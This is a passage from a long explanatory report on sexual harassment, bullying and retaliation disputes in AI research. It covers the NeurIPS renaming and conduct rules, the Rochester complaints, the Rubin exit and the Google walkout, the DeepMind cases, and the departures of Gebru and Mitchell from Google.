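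Some women also objected to changing the name. Quartz quoted one who found it offensive that the board would consider doing so "because of an adolescent reference to a woman's body". She felt this showed that the board saw her "as a woman first and a scientist second". Another woman wanted the change and wrote, "I'm embarrassed every time I have to say the name of the conference."

These comments bear on the best argument Witten and colleagues made about the poll, which was that the board should not have given one person's discomfort with the name the same weight as another person's preference for keeping it. Statisticians weigh false alarms and missed cases by the harm each does. Witten and colleagues applied the same principle to the poll and argued that a minority harmed by a name should not need a majority vote to change it. The reasoning is sound if the other side would lose only a familiar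 acronym, but it is less decisive if some of the women who opposed the change found the change itself demeaning. The poll didn't show how many of the 117 felt that way.

Witten and colleagues also pointed out that a poll of past attendees leaves out anyone who had stayed away because of the name or the culture around it. This omission probably made support for changing the name look lower than it was, though nobody has measured how many people, if any, stayed away for these reasons.

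The acronym NIPS fits the definition of gender harassment awkwardly, because it was an accident and most people used it without thinking of the slang. The jokes, T-shirts and links that played on the slang fit much better. An adviser who sends a student such a link is engaging in crude sexual behaviour towards someone whose career depends on him. The strongest argument for the new name, NeurIPS, is practical, since the change took little effort and removed an easy excuse for such conduct.

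Supporters of the campaign also reported harassment and intimidation. Anandkumar told Gizmodo that trolls had harassed her on social media, and that many women had written to her about bullying and about senior men who ordered them not to sign. Witten and colleagues described abuse, much of it anonymous, that included threats of physical violence. They also described students who kept quiet for fear of retaliation by their advisers. These are the campaigners' own reports, but they match what research on hostile climates would predict, since the students feared what powerful people would do to those who spoke up.

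### Celeste Kidd's keynote

On 9 December 2019, Celeste Kidd, a cognitive psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the opening keynote at NeurIPS in Vancouver. She spent most of it on what computer scientists should know about how people form beliefs, and ended by discussing sexual harassment, including her own experience at the University of Rochester, which she had left the previous year. The audience gave her a standing ovation, which AIhub's *NeurIPS continues to grow in size and diversity initiatives* (2019) called uncommon at academic conferences.

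She addressed men who had become afraid to mentor women in case an innocent mistake ended their careers. Kahn reports that she told them they had been misled, because in the vast majority of cases women make allegations only after egregious misconduct and at the risk of retaliation. She said the men were probably safe unless they were "deeply doing wrong." Her claim about when women make allegations fits the wider evidence that few targets report harassment and that formal complaints tend to concern more serious conduct. Her reassurance is therefore reasonable for the typical case, but low reporting rates cannot show whether a particular allegation is true.

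Kidd also warned men not to be fooled when a colleague accused of something serious apologises for something minor and calls the rest a misunderstanding. She said this was a standard response and makes the person complaining look confused. The response by itself is weak evidence in either direction, because although it may well be common among the guilty, someone who had done only the minor thing would respond in the same way.

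### The Rochester complaints

The dispute behind her remarks concerned T. Florian Jaeger, a professor in Rochester's department of brain and cognitive sciences. The department's subject overlaps with AI and its researchers speak at AI conferences, but it was not an AI department. Current and former staff and students accused Jaeger of sexual harassment, and accused the university of mishandling their complaints and retaliating against those who complained. Jaeger denied the accusations.

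The University of Rochester investigated Jaeger in 2016 and concluded that he had not broken its policies and that the university had not retaliated, according to its magazine, Rochester Review (2018). On 30 August 2017, Kidd and seven current and former colleagues took the matter to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces civil rights law at work. Nine people later sued the university, its president and its provost in federal court, but did not sue Jaeger.

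The university's board of trustees hired a team under Mary Jo White, a former federal prosecutor and head of the US financial markets regulator, to investigate again. The investigation took three and a half months and cost the university $4.5 million. White's law firm, Debevoise & Plimpton, presented the findings in *The Report of the Independent Investigation* (11 January 2018). According to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *U. of Rochester Report on Professor's Alleged Harassment Gets Mixed Reviews* (2018), the investigation found that Jaeger's behaviour was inappropriate, unprofessional and offensive, and that he had shown "gross lapses of judgment" in becoming sexually involved with students, but that he had not violated any university policy in force at the time. It also found that his conduct had harmed some people, that the university had handled the complaints properly, and that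 it had not retaliated, according to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *Panel Backs University's Handling of Misconduct Complaints* (2018).

The definition of harassment in Rochester's policy helps reconcile the two halves of that result. According to the report, as quoted in a University of Rochester article, the policy followed the narrower legal definition, which covered only quid pro quo harassment and a hostile environment. A sexual relationship between a professor and a willing student might therefore fall outside it. The investigation determined whether Jaeger had broken the rules. It did not find that nothing had happened or that the complainants had made things up.

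In a statement that the local radio station WEOS published in full, Jaeger said the findings confirmed "for the third time" that he had not sexually harassed any students. Towler wrote in a Rochester newspaper that the complainants held their own press conference on the day of the report and said they would introduce evidence in court contradicting the report. White had also recommended changes, including better training and an annual public report on complaints.

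Joel Seligman, the university's president, resigned the same day, although the report cleared him of wrongdoing. He had told the trustees of his decision before they saw the findings. The report also accidentally disclosed the names of witnesses who had been promised confidentiality by the investigators, as Law & Crime reported. Such a mistake can deter people from cooperating with later investigations.

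Kidd and Steven Piantadosi, another complainant, resigned in 2018. *Two University of Rochester Professors Resign in Protest* (Charuchandra) reports that Jaeger's lawyers called their resignation letter misleading and said their actions had damaged his personal and professional life. Jessica Cantlon, who had also complained, moved to Carnegie Mellon University. The complainants' lead lawyer said her clients had to leave jobs, collaborations and a community they loved before the case ended. Jaeger was on leave during the investigation but was still teaching in the department in March 2020, according to the student newspaper, Campus Times (2020).

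That month the university settled with the nine plaintiffs for $9.4 million. WXXI News reported that no party admitted liability or fault, and that the university said its insurer's willingness to pay the whole sum had influenced its decision to settle. In a joint statement, the university thanked its former professors and students for coming forward. The plaintiffs' lawyer told Campus Times that around 20 other people affected by Jaeger's alleged conduct received part of the money. By then the university had revised its misconduct procedures, introduced mandatory bias training for faculty and created an office of equity and inclusion.

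A payment of that size suggests that the plaintiffs had a case worth settling, but it doesn't overturn the investigation's findings, because no court ruled on the facts. The clearest result is that several of those who complained ended up at other universities while the man they complained about kept his post.

### NeurIPS's conduct rules in practice

After the 2017 meeting, the NeurIPS organisers surveyed attendees. Kahn writes, without giving figures, that many reported sexual harassment and said the conference tolerated a sexist atmosphere. In 2018 the board strengthened the code of conduct, appointed two diversity and inclusion chairs, and provided childcare at the conference. Kahn adds that many women found that year's meeting more welcoming. By 2019 Heller, who had joined Google while keeping a post at Duke, was one of the diversity chairs.

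The current *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Code of Conduct* applies to everyone who takes part in NeurIPS, including sponsors. It bans sexual harassment, unwelcome attention, inappropriate physical contact and sexual images or activities, and states that "just joking" is not an acceptable response. People can report an incident by email or to a human resources consultant at the conference. The foundation promises a reply within 24 hours during the event and within two weeks at other times.

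NeurIPS's *Code of Conduct Procedures* partly close the gap that Heller's account revealed. Counsellors with human resources experience investigate complaints and recommend a response. The foundation can expel someone, bar them from future events or from submitting papers, and report them to their employer or research funders. Late reporting is not grounds for dismissing a complaint, which matters for people like Lum, who waited seven years. The accused can appeal to an ethics and grievance committee, which also reviews the rules every year.

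The rules would clearly have covered Carlin's joke at the closing party, and also a sponsor's offensive party if it used the conference's name. They might not have covered the alleged incident in the water, because the foundation disclaims responsibility for behaviour at hotels, restaurants and other places outside its official events. But its counsellors will consider any issue people bring to them. Private messages in later years, like those Lum described, would have been even harder to deal with.

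Two other provisions could discourage complaints. The foundation may review a situation without the consent of the person who reported it, which helps when others are at risk but denies that person the decision. The code also forbids "false claims or accusations" about the conference's business. It promises no retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith, but the rule might still deter people from criticising the organisers in public. Neither document requires the foundation to publish the number of complaints or their outcomes, so outsiders cannot tell how well the system works.

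In 2025 a security failure at OpenReview, a website many AI conferences use for peer review, exposed the identities of people involved in reviewing. Authors could find out who had rejected their papers. In *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct*, the NeurIPS organisers warned that sharing the leaked names, harassing reviewers or retaliating against them would bring the maximum penalties, including removal from the conference and bans.

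NeurIPS's childcare was full in 2024 and again in 2025, when the conference closed reservations for the San Diego meeting. For 2026 it offers free places in all three of its locations, Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, first-come, first-served, according to NeurIPS's *Family & Attendee Support*. Parents in Sydney and Atlanta must stay at the venue while their children are in care. The service therefore helps them attend talks, but not the dinners and company receptions elsewhere in the city where much of the recruiting happens.

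NeurIPS had long supported the affinity group Women in Machine Learning, and in 2018 it extended its support to Black in AI, Queer in AI, LatinX in AI and Jews in ML. Seven affinity groups took part in 2019, and four of them held their own workshops. The organisers also added social events that year for students without invitations to company parties. NeurIPS (2025) listed six groups for that year's meeting, including Indigenous in AI/ML and Muslims in ML. Black in AI was not among them, although the conference still named it in 2026 as an example of a group that could apply.

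The newer groups are organised more around region and resources. Africa in AI is holding its first NeurIPS workshop in 2026, and GlobalSouthAI brings together researchers with little computing power or funding (Cintas, Sahni and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Affinity Events*). Attendance at Muslims in ML grew from about 100 at its first workshop in 2020 to more than 300 in 2025. The NeurIPS (2026) call for proposals now requires groups that want to hold an event to sign an agreement on community guidelines and conduct, so their organisers share responsibility for how people behave there.

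## Complaints against senior people at Google and DeepMind

Conference organisers can ban a researcher from a meeting, but an employer can read his emails, question his colleagues and dismiss him. An employer also has more to lose, because the accused may have built its main product or be someone a competitor would hire. Critics have accused two Alphabet companies, Google and DeepMind, of letting such concerns affect how they handled complaints. DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, is a London AI lab that Google bought in 2014.

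### Andy Rubin's departure from Google

Andy Rubin co-founded Android, whose software runs most of the world's smartphones, and joined Google when it bought Android in 2005. He led Google's Android division, then its robotics division, and left in October 2014.

Four years later, The New York Times reported why Rubin had left Google. *Google Paid Android Inventor Andy Rubin $90 Million to Keep Quiet* (Fleishman, 2018) summarises the newspaper's account. In 2014 a woman from the Android division told Google's human resources department that Rubin, with whom she had been in a relationship, had forced her into oral sex in a hotel room the year before. Google investigated and found the accusation credible. Larry Page, a Google co-founder and its chief executive at the time, decided that Rubin should leave, and the company paid him $90 million. Google did not deny the substance of the story.

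Andy Rubin's spokesperson told the Times that Rubin had left of his own accord, had not engaged in misconduct, and had only had consensual relationships, none with anyone who reported directly to him. Rubin called the report part of a "smear campaign" to disparage him during a divorce and custody battle (Hamilton, 2018, *Android creator Andy Rubin says the 'wild' allegations about his sexual misconduct*). Google judged only whether the accusation was believable, and no court has ruled on what happened in the hotel room.

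The most detailed account of the steps comes from shareholders who later sued Alphabet's directors and whose lawyers had reviewed 1,900 pages of internal documents. Judge Brian Walsh of the Superior Court of California set out their allegations in *In re Alphabet Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2020), without ruling on whether they were true. The shareholders alleged that in August 2014, with the investigation well under way, Page proposed giving Rubin stock worth $150 million. They said internal emails showed that Page approved the grant himself and got the board pay committee's agreement only afterwards. The Times had found it unclear whether Page or the board knew of the investigation at that point.

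Rubin would not receive any of the stock before July 2015. He also owed Google $14 million, which it had lent him in 2012 for a beach house in Japan. The shareholders argued that once Google had found the accusation credible, it could have dismissed him for misconduct, paid him nothing and demanded the loan back. Instead, the pay committee approved $90 million in cash and let him delay repaying the loan. Google did not disclose why he was leaving, and he reportedly received a "hero's farewell".

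Rubin went on to found a venture capital firm and a phone maker, Essential. Alphabet knew about the finding, and according to the shareholders it invested millions of dollars in his new venture. His other investors and the people who worked for him had no official way to learn about the finding. The Information, a technology news site, first made the complaint public in November 2017. Rubin, who said the relationship had been consensual, then took a leave of absence from Essential.

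The shareholders described a similar departure by Amit Singhal, the head of Google's search division. In 2015 an employee said he had groped her at a work event. Google found her account credible, although there were no witnesses, and allowed him to resign. The pay committee approved an exit agreement worth $35 million to $45 million within hours, by one-line emails. Less than a year after that, Uber hired him as head of engineering. Within weeks, a news site reported that he had left Google after an accusation of misconduct. Singhal denied harassing anyone.

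Another allegation concerned Google X, the company's research and development arm. A hardware engineer who interviewed for a job there in 2013 said that a director later invited her to a desert festival, asked her to take off her shirt and offered her a back rub. She said she refused, but gave in to a neck rub when he insisted. A few weeks later Google told her, without explanation, that she had not got the job. When she reported the incident two years later, a human resources official told her that her account was "more likely than not" true and that Google had taken "appropriate action", and asked her to keep quiet. The director resigned on 30 October 2018, five days after the Times published its story. Of the three cases, this is the closest to a research group. As a job applicant, the woman had less protection than employees did.

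Hours after the Times story appeared, Sundar Pichai, who had succeeded Page as Google's chief executive, told staff by email that Google had fired 48 people over sexual misconduct in the previous two years, including 13 "senior managers and above", and that none had received an exit package. Android Authority (2018) pointed out that the email did not explain Rubin's case. The figures would not have included Rubin, because he had resigned rather than been fired, and had left four years earlier.

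The 13 senior managers made up 27 percent of those fired, probably more than their share of Google's workforce. This is evidence that Google did not protect everyone of high rank, although a senior manager ranks far below someone like Rubin. Google also did not publish the number of complaints at each level, so outsiders cannot calculate how often a complaint led to dismissal.

### The walkout and forced arbitration

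On 1 November 2018, a week after the story, more than 20,000 Google employees and contractors in 50 cities walked out, by the organisers' count, as reported by Segarra (2018), in *More Than 20,000 Google Employees Participated in Walkout Over Sexual Harassment Policy*. Management had approved the protest. The demands, listed by Meyer (2018), in *Google Employees Are Staging Walk-Outs Over Sexual Harassment Across the Globe*, were:

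- an employee representative on the board
- safer and more effective ways to report harassment
- public figures on harassment
- more equal pay and opportunity
- an end to forced arbitration, a contract term that sends disputes to a private arbitrator and keeps them out of court

Colorlines' *Google Employees Walk Out to Protest Discrimination* reports that the organisers wrote that the stories in the Times were familiar and that staff shared their own "in hushed tones to trusted peers". Researchers have found similar whisper networks in academic science. Forced arbitration makes such networks more necessary, because it leaves no public record for later colleagues or employers to check.

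Within a week, on 8 November, Google agreed to stop forcing claims of sexual harassment or assault into arbitration, WRAL reported. The organisers objected that the change covered only full-time employees, although contractors had joined the walkout, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2018). By the time of the 2020 settlement, Google had ended mandatory arbitration for all employment disputes, including those with contract and temporary staff. A 2022 federal law allowed anyone in the United States with a harassment or assault claim to refuse arbitration.

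Two of the organisers, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, accused Google in an internal letter in April 2019 of retaliating against them (Kowitt, 2019). According to the shareholders' complaint, two organisers later left the company, and over a thousand employees staged a sit-in on 1 May.

### The shareholder suits and the 2020 settlement

Shareholders sued Alphabet's directors over the exit payments, and five of these lawsuits reached the California court in early 2019. They were derivative actions, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, so any damages would have gone to Alphabet and not to the women who had complained.

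Alphabet's board appointed two outside directors, Roger Ferguson and Ann Mather, to investigate the claims. The board considered both independent, although both were defendants. Ferguson had joined the board in 2016, after the payments. Their lawyers reviewed more than 40,000 documents and interviewed 19 people.

The two directors concluded that the pay committee had considered the payments properly and had reasonable business grounds for them, including keeping Rubin and Singhal, who both had "enormous competitive value", from working for competitors. The directors accepted that the committee should ideally have known more about the investigation into Rubin before it decided, but found no evidence that managers had tried to hide anything.

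This defence is partly reasonable, because an agreement not to compete can be worth a lot of money. But it is strongest for the people a competitor would most like to hire. A company that follows it will pay a sought-after employee to leave quietly after conduct for which it would dismiss an ordinary engineer, and the shareholders called this a double standard.

Walsh called the merits "hotly disputed" and did not decide them. He gave the settlement preliminary approval in October 2020 and final approval on 30 November, according to Cohen Milstein, one of the law firms that brought the case. Under its main terms:

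- Google may not pay severance to anyone it dismisses for sexual harassment, sexual misconduct or retaliation, or who leaves while under investigation for it, unless the board reviews exceptional circumstances.
- When Google finds that a senior executive has committed serious misconduct of this kind, the pay committee must report that executive's pay to the full board, then and for three more years.
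- Human resources staff must check on people who complained every six months for two years, unless they decline.
- Google continues to let people who settle harassment or retaliation claims discuss what happened to them, and Alphabet encourages its other companies to do the same.
- Those other companies also stop forcing harassment, discrimination and retaliation claims into arbitration.
- Google's policies must explicitly cover conduct outside the office and during hiring.
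- Alphabet spends $310 million over up to ten years on DEI programmes, and sets up an advisory council with outside experts.

Alphabet itself spends the $310 million that got most of the headlines, partly on computer science education and on recruiting people from underrepresented groups. None of it is compensation. Rubin and Singhal did not have to repay anything, because the settlement released the claims against them. The plaintiffs expected that even a win would recover only $50 million to $65 million for the sexual misconduct claims, about half the value of the two exit packages.

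The severance rule matters more because it bars the kind of payment Google made to Rubin. But an executive who resigns before anyone opens an investigation can still receive a package. The settlement also left some of the walkout's demands unmet. Alphabet must report figures on harassment complaints to the board but does not have to publish them, and the settlement does not add an employee representative to the board. Alphabet promised to keep the workplace measures for at least five years, so it could have dropped them from around the end of 2025.

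### Bullying complaints against Mustafa Suleyman

Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and ran the division that looked for practical uses for its research. In 2021, the news site Insider reported that employees had complained for years that he bullied and publicly humiliated people. At least two incidents led to confidential settlements of more than $150,000 each, according to Tech Brew's *After DeepMind's cofounder was placed on leave for bullying, Google promoted him* (2021). DeepMind put him on leave in July 2019, after employees reported his conduct, and had an outside lawyer investigate the complaints.

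At the time, the company publicly gave a different explanation. It said that the decision was mutual, that he was "taking some time out right now after ten hectic years", and that it expected him back by the end of the year (*Google DeepMind co-founder placed on leave 'until end of the year'*, Digital Health, 2019). *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* (Turner and Bergen, 2019) linked the leave to controversy over some of his projects. In December he announced that he was moving to Google.

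The bullying complaints became public in January 2021, when The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind had taken away most of Mustafa Suleyman's management duties because of them. Google and DeepMind then confirmed that they had used an external lawyer, and said that Suleyman was taking training to address "areas of concern" and was not managing large teams. They would not disclose the lawyer's conclusions, according to *DeepMind co founder Mustafa Suleyman investigated over management style*, a CNBC report carried by The Standard. Suleyman told the Journal that he had driven people too hard and that he apologised "unequivocally to those who were affected", and he later said he had "really screwed up".

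His career continued to advance. Tech Brew reported that by August 2021 Google had promoted him to a post two steps below Pichai. He became vice president of AI product management and AI policy. In January 2022 he left for the venture capital firm Greylock. He then co-founded the AI company Inflection and became its chief executive. In November 2026 he was chief executive of Microsoft AI (Abhijith M B, 2026, *Really, really nervous*).

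Nobody in these reports accused Suleyman of sexual misconduct. His case also differs from Rubin's because later employers could find out about the complaints. Google already knew about them when it took him on, and anyone who hired him after January 2021 could read about them in the press, so secrecy does not explain his later posts. But outsiders could not read the lawyer's conclusions, which are needed to judge whether training and a smaller team were a fair response. Eileen Burbidge, a venture capitalist who had served on an outside board that reviewed DeepMind's health work, told CNBC she was glad that the companies had taken the claims seriously and that Suleyman had apologised, and that she was still a fan.

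People who had complained about him may have seen it differently, because two years later he held a more senior post at the parent company. Seeing this can also discourage colleagues from complaining about someone else.

### A sexual misconduct complaint at DeepMind

In March 2022 a former DeepMind employee published an open letter about how the lab had handled her complaint against a senior researcher. The Financial Times, which called her Julia to protect her identity, reported her allegations that he had sexually assaulted her twice and had sent her messages in which he threatened suicide and alluded to earlier rapes. Fortune (2022) gives the newspaper's chronology along with DeepMind's replies:

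| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| September 2019 | DeepMind tells the researcher to have no further contact with her, by the company's account |
| December 2019 | She files an internal complaint |
| May 2020 | A first investigation ends, and she appeals against its conclusions |
| July 2020 | DeepMind resolves the complaint |
| September 2020 | DeepMind dismisses the researcher without severance |

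Julia and DeepMind disagree about what happened before the researcher's dismissal. She told the Financial Times that the company placed no restrictions on him and that he continued to contact her. DeepMind denied this and pointed to its instruction of September 2019. He could have continued to contact her despite the instruction if nobody enforced it.

The September date also helps explain why accounts differ on how long the process took. The newspaper counted seven months from complaint to resolution. But according to City AM's *Ex-DeepMind employee says AI firm sought to 'salvage' its reputation*, Julia wrote that the researcher had stayed in his job for more than a year after she first complained officially. If DeepMind was telling him to stay away from her in September 2019, it knew of a problem about three months before the December complaint and a year before it dismissed him.

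The company also told Julia to stay out of the building where the researcher worked, for her own safety, and not to tell anyone about the complaint, including her manager. Her manager, who did not know why she was avoiding the building, repeatedly pressed her to attend meetings there. Confidentiality during an investigation can protect both sides and keep witnesses from influencing each other, but here it made a safety measure unworkable. *Google AI Unit's High Ideals Are Tainted With Secrecy*, a newspaper column by Olson, criticised the company for preventing Julia from speaking to colleagues and managers, and reported that DeepMind later conceded an error.

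A slow investigation can also leave a complainant too late to take legal action. At the time, British employees had three months less one day from the last incident to take a claim to an employment tribunal, a specialist court for disputes at work. If the last incident had been in December 2019, Julia's time would have run out in March 2020, two months before the first investigation ended, though the continued contact she described might have extended it. She and Matt Whaley, an official of the trade union Unite, suggested that DeepMind and Alphabet might be slow on purpose. DeepMind said this was wrong, and neither Julia nor Whaley produced direct evidence of intent. A complainant can miss the deadline even when the investigation is honest but slow.

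Whaley said that since 2018 he had advised five DeepMind employees, including Julia, on complaints of sexual harassment, and several on complaints of bullying. He told Fortune that Julia's was not the worst case but that non-disclosure agreements prevented him from saying more. The people he had helped came away with the impression that the company cared more about "the desirability of the perpetrator's technical skills" than about their safety. Two other former employees told the Financial Times that DeepMind put its brand and the reputation of its top researchers first. All of these accounts come from one side, from people who were unhappy with the process. Five complaints in about four years, at a lab that grew to more than 1,000 people, are also weak evidence of how common harassment was there, since most targets never complain.

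DeepMind dismissed a senior researcher and paid him no severance, whereas Google had paid Rubin $90 million six years earlier. This outcome does not fit the idea that DeepMind protected its researchers whatever they did. The better-supported criticism is that the process took too long, put much of the burden on the person complaining, and reached its result only after she appealed. Press reports did not name the researcher, so another lab that wanted to hire him would have had to learn of the dismissal from DeepMind, from him or from rumour.

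DeepMind said it had thoroughly investigated the complaint and was sorry for what its former employee had experienced. Since the first investigation it had told staff more clearly how to raise concerns, trained its investigators further, and given people more support during investigations. Julia had asked for more specific commitments: decisions within two weeks and never later than two months, an end to non-disclosure agreements for victims, better anonymous reporting, and regular outside audits that staff could read. She wrote that she had spent nine months trying to persuade the company to adopt them. In a second letter, in April 2022, she called its response "vague platitudes".

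### A tribunal ruling in 2026

A more recent complaint at Google did reach a judgment, although it came from advertising sales, not AI research. In August 2022, Victoria Woodall, a senior manager in Google's British sales team, passed on a client's complaint that a male manager had made explicit sexual comments at a meeting. According to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, Google's internal investigation found that he had touched two female colleagues without their consent and that his behaviour amounted to sexual harassment. Google dismissed him.

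Woodall later lost her own job and claimed that Google had made her redundant in retaliation for her report. She also said her boss had conducted a "relentless campaign" against her. Google replied that she had become "paranoid" and had begun to see ordinary business decisions as sinister. The Employment Tribunal rejected her claims in *Ms V Woodall v Google UK Ltd* (2026), published in March. It concluded that the decision to cut her post had no connection with her report, according to HRKatha's *Google wins tribunal case as whistleblower retaliation claim is dismissed* (2026). The public learned what Google's investigators had found about the manager only because Woodall took the company to a tribunal, where reporters could see the documents.

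## The departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell from Google

Woodall argued that Google had punished her for reporting a colleague. A few years earlier, two AI researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had accused the company of punishing people who complained, in a dispute that also involved a research paper. They led Google's Ethical AI team, about a dozen people who studied the social effects of AI. Gebru's job ended in December 2020, and Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021.

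The fullest account is Simonite's (2021) Wired investigation, *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. It relies heavily on Gebru's memories and notes and on Google employees who spoke anonymously, so it gives her side in more detail than the company's.

### Complaints before the paper

Mitchell joined Google in 2016 and formed the team the following year. Gebru became its joint leader in September 2018. She had co-founded Black in AI and co-written Gender Shades, a study of errors in face analysis software. Women who had worked at Google Brain, the lab the team belonged to, had warned her that the company was hostile to women and people of colour. She also remembered a Google party at the 2015 NeurIPS conference, where strangers in Google Research T-shirts had surrounded her for photographs. One man grabbed her for a hug, and another kissed her on the cheek.

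Two months after starting, Gebru joined the 2018 walkout and wrote on an internal mailing list about "toxic men" and the lack of women in senior posts. She and Mitchell then took their own cases to Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research. Mitchell said she had missed promotions and raises because performance reviews unfairly described her as uncollaborative. Gebru said Google Brain had hired a less experienced man at a more senior level. Google promoted Gebru, and Dean let Mitchell change supervisors.

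In another complaint, Gebru and a colleague warned Dean that a male researcher had previously been accused of sexual harassment. According to Simonite, managers did not appear to act until several people at Google also accused the man, and the company then fired him. Google told Bloomberg that it began investigating as soon as it received reports, and that he left before it had finished. His lawyers accused the two women of defamation, and Google's lawyers advised the women to hire their own lawyers. The lawyers they hired told Google that it had a duty to represent its employees, and the women heard little more about the matter after that.

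In 2019 Gebru, Mitchell and two others circulated a document that said Google's research teams treated women as "punching bags". Some colleagues thought Gebru went too far. One researcher told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm" and that people avoided certain technical topics for fear of an argument about race or gender. The researcher cited a dispute on a mailing list in summer 2020. Gebru pointed out that a new text-generating system could produce racist and sexist language, and when others carried on without mentioning her comment, she accused them of ignoring her. She agreed that the argument became heated but thought it had been productive.

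### What the paper argued

Large language models are programs that learn to predict words from huge amounts of text, and most chatbots now run on them. In 2020 Google was already using one, BERT, in its search engine. That September, 40 Google employees met to discuss the technology's future without inviting anyone from Gebru's team, though two other teams working on responsible AI attended.

The same month, Gebru contacted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and they decided to write about the risks. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three other members of her team. The group submitted the paper in October to the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, according to Sánchez García and Gasser's *Stochastic Parrots*.

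*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) reports no new experiments. It makes four main arguments, which were also in the draft that Google objected to.

The first argument is about environmental harm. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. They argue that climate change hits poor communities first, and that these communities benefit least from models that work mainly in English. But 284 tonnes is an extreme case. The same source estimated that one training run of BERT emitted about 0.65 tonnes.

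The paper's second subject is training data. OpenAI chose the text for an earlier model, GPT-2, by following links from Reddit, and 67 percent of Reddit's US users were men. Filtering can make such imbalances worse. The makers of one dataset removed every page that contained any of about 400 banned words, mostly related to sex, which probably excluded many pages written by and for gay and transgender people. Nobody can check a dataset too large to document, so Bender and colleagues recommended collecting only as much text as a team can document.

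Third, they argued that the race for bigger models was taking effort away from better research. They wrote that a model learns only the form of language, so it can do well on a test of understanding by using accidental clues in the questions.

Finally, fluent text misleads people because they assume someone meant it. Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. They warned that extremists could use such text for recruitment. Their example of misplaced trust was the arrest of a Palestinian man by Israeli police after software translated his "good morning" on Facebook as "attack them".

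### From the order to withdraw to the end of Gebru's job

Several people at Google knew about the paper early. In October 2020 Dean gave Gebru a very positive annual review, and when she mentioned the draft, he replied that he would learn from reading it.

In late November Megan Kacholia, the executive above Gebru's manager, called Gebru to a video meeting at short notice. By Gebru's account, Kacholia told her to withdraw the paper, or remove her own name and those of several team members, by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia gave only vague reasons. On Thanksgiving Day Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, read her a document that listed the paper's faults, but he had orders not to send it to her. According to her notes, it said that the paper was too bleak and that Google had "engineered" its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described. Gebru sent Kacholia a six-page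 reply the next day, asking how she could revise the paper.

On 30 November Kacholia asked for confirmation that the paper would be withdrawn or lose its connection with Google. On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google both told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent review process. If Google refused, she said, she would leave after she had time to prepare her team.

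The second email went to an internal mailing list for women at Google Brain and their supporters. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* gives the full text. Gebru told colleagues to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference". She wrote that only about 14 percent of the organisation's hires that year were women, that Bengio had reached 39 percent without any incentive to do so, and that leaders faced no consequences for poor results. She said the order to withdraw the paper silenced "marginalized voices", and recommended holding leaders accountable and seeking outside pressure, for example from Congress.

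On 2 December Kacholia rejected the offer. She wrote that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects", because parts of the message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru announced on Twitter that Google had fired her.

### Did she resign, and did the paper fall short?

Google has always said that Gebru resigned. In an email to staff on 3 December, which Platformer also published, Dean wrote that she had threatened to leave unless Google met several conditions, including naming everyone he and Kacholia had consulted. He said the company accepted her decision to resign.

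Google's claim that Gebru resigned and her claim that she was fired are both partly right. She did offer to leave if Google refused her conditions, and Google didn't have to accept them. But she proposed to leave later, on a date still to be agreed, and Google ended her job immediately because of something else she had written.

Dean also wrote that the authors gave reviewers a day's notice when Google requires two weeks, and that the paper was approved and submitted before the reviewers had responded. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the project before she began, and had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers. Telling staff about a project early doesn't give reviewers two weeks with the finished text, so Dean may well have been right about the notice. However, the short notice doesn't explain why the authors had to withdraw the paper, since Google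 could have reviewed it late and asked for changes.

Dean also objected that the paper ignored relevant research on making large models more efficient and on reducing their bias. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reported that the draft had 128 references and mentioned work on smaller, cheaper models and on measuring bias. Dean's criticism had some basis, because measuring bias is different from reducing it, and even the published version covers detecting bias more than removing it. But authors normally respond to such comments by adding references, and Bender said she was open to suggestions. Nicolas Le Roux, a researcher at Google, wrote that reviewers had only ever checked his papers for sensitive information, "never for the quality of the literature review".

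The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, which undermines the claim that it was too poor to publish. The faults Dean cited therefore look real but minor, and concern about how the paper would reflect on Google's products explains the order better. Dean does not mention this concern in his email, but the document that Bengio read out apparently did.

### Mitchell's dismissal

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised staff in December that the company would look into how Gebru had left. According to Columbia Journalism Review, he wrote that Google had to accept responsibility for the unhappy departure of a prominent Black woman. Gebru replied that he had not apologised for what the company did to her. Her former team wrote to him asking for an apology, her reinstatement and Kacholia's removal from their management.

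Sources inside Google told Simonite that Mitchell had written a program to search her work email for notes about incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her, saying on 20 January 2021 that she had triggered a security system. She had also criticised the company on Twitter that month, writing that it had a problem with "consistently alienating Black women".

On 19 February Mitchell tweeted, "I'm fired." Google said in a statement, quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), that a review had found several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell's lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

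These explanations are compatible. Mitchell could have broken the rules on data while gathering evidence of discrimination, and notes about colleagues' behaviour may well contain private information. An employer can legitimately dismiss someone for taking confidential files, but it can also use a rule it seldom enforces to get rid of a critic. Google did not say in its statement what she copied or what it did when other employees copied similar material, and a reader would need to know both to tell which happened here.

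### What changed at Google and elsewhere

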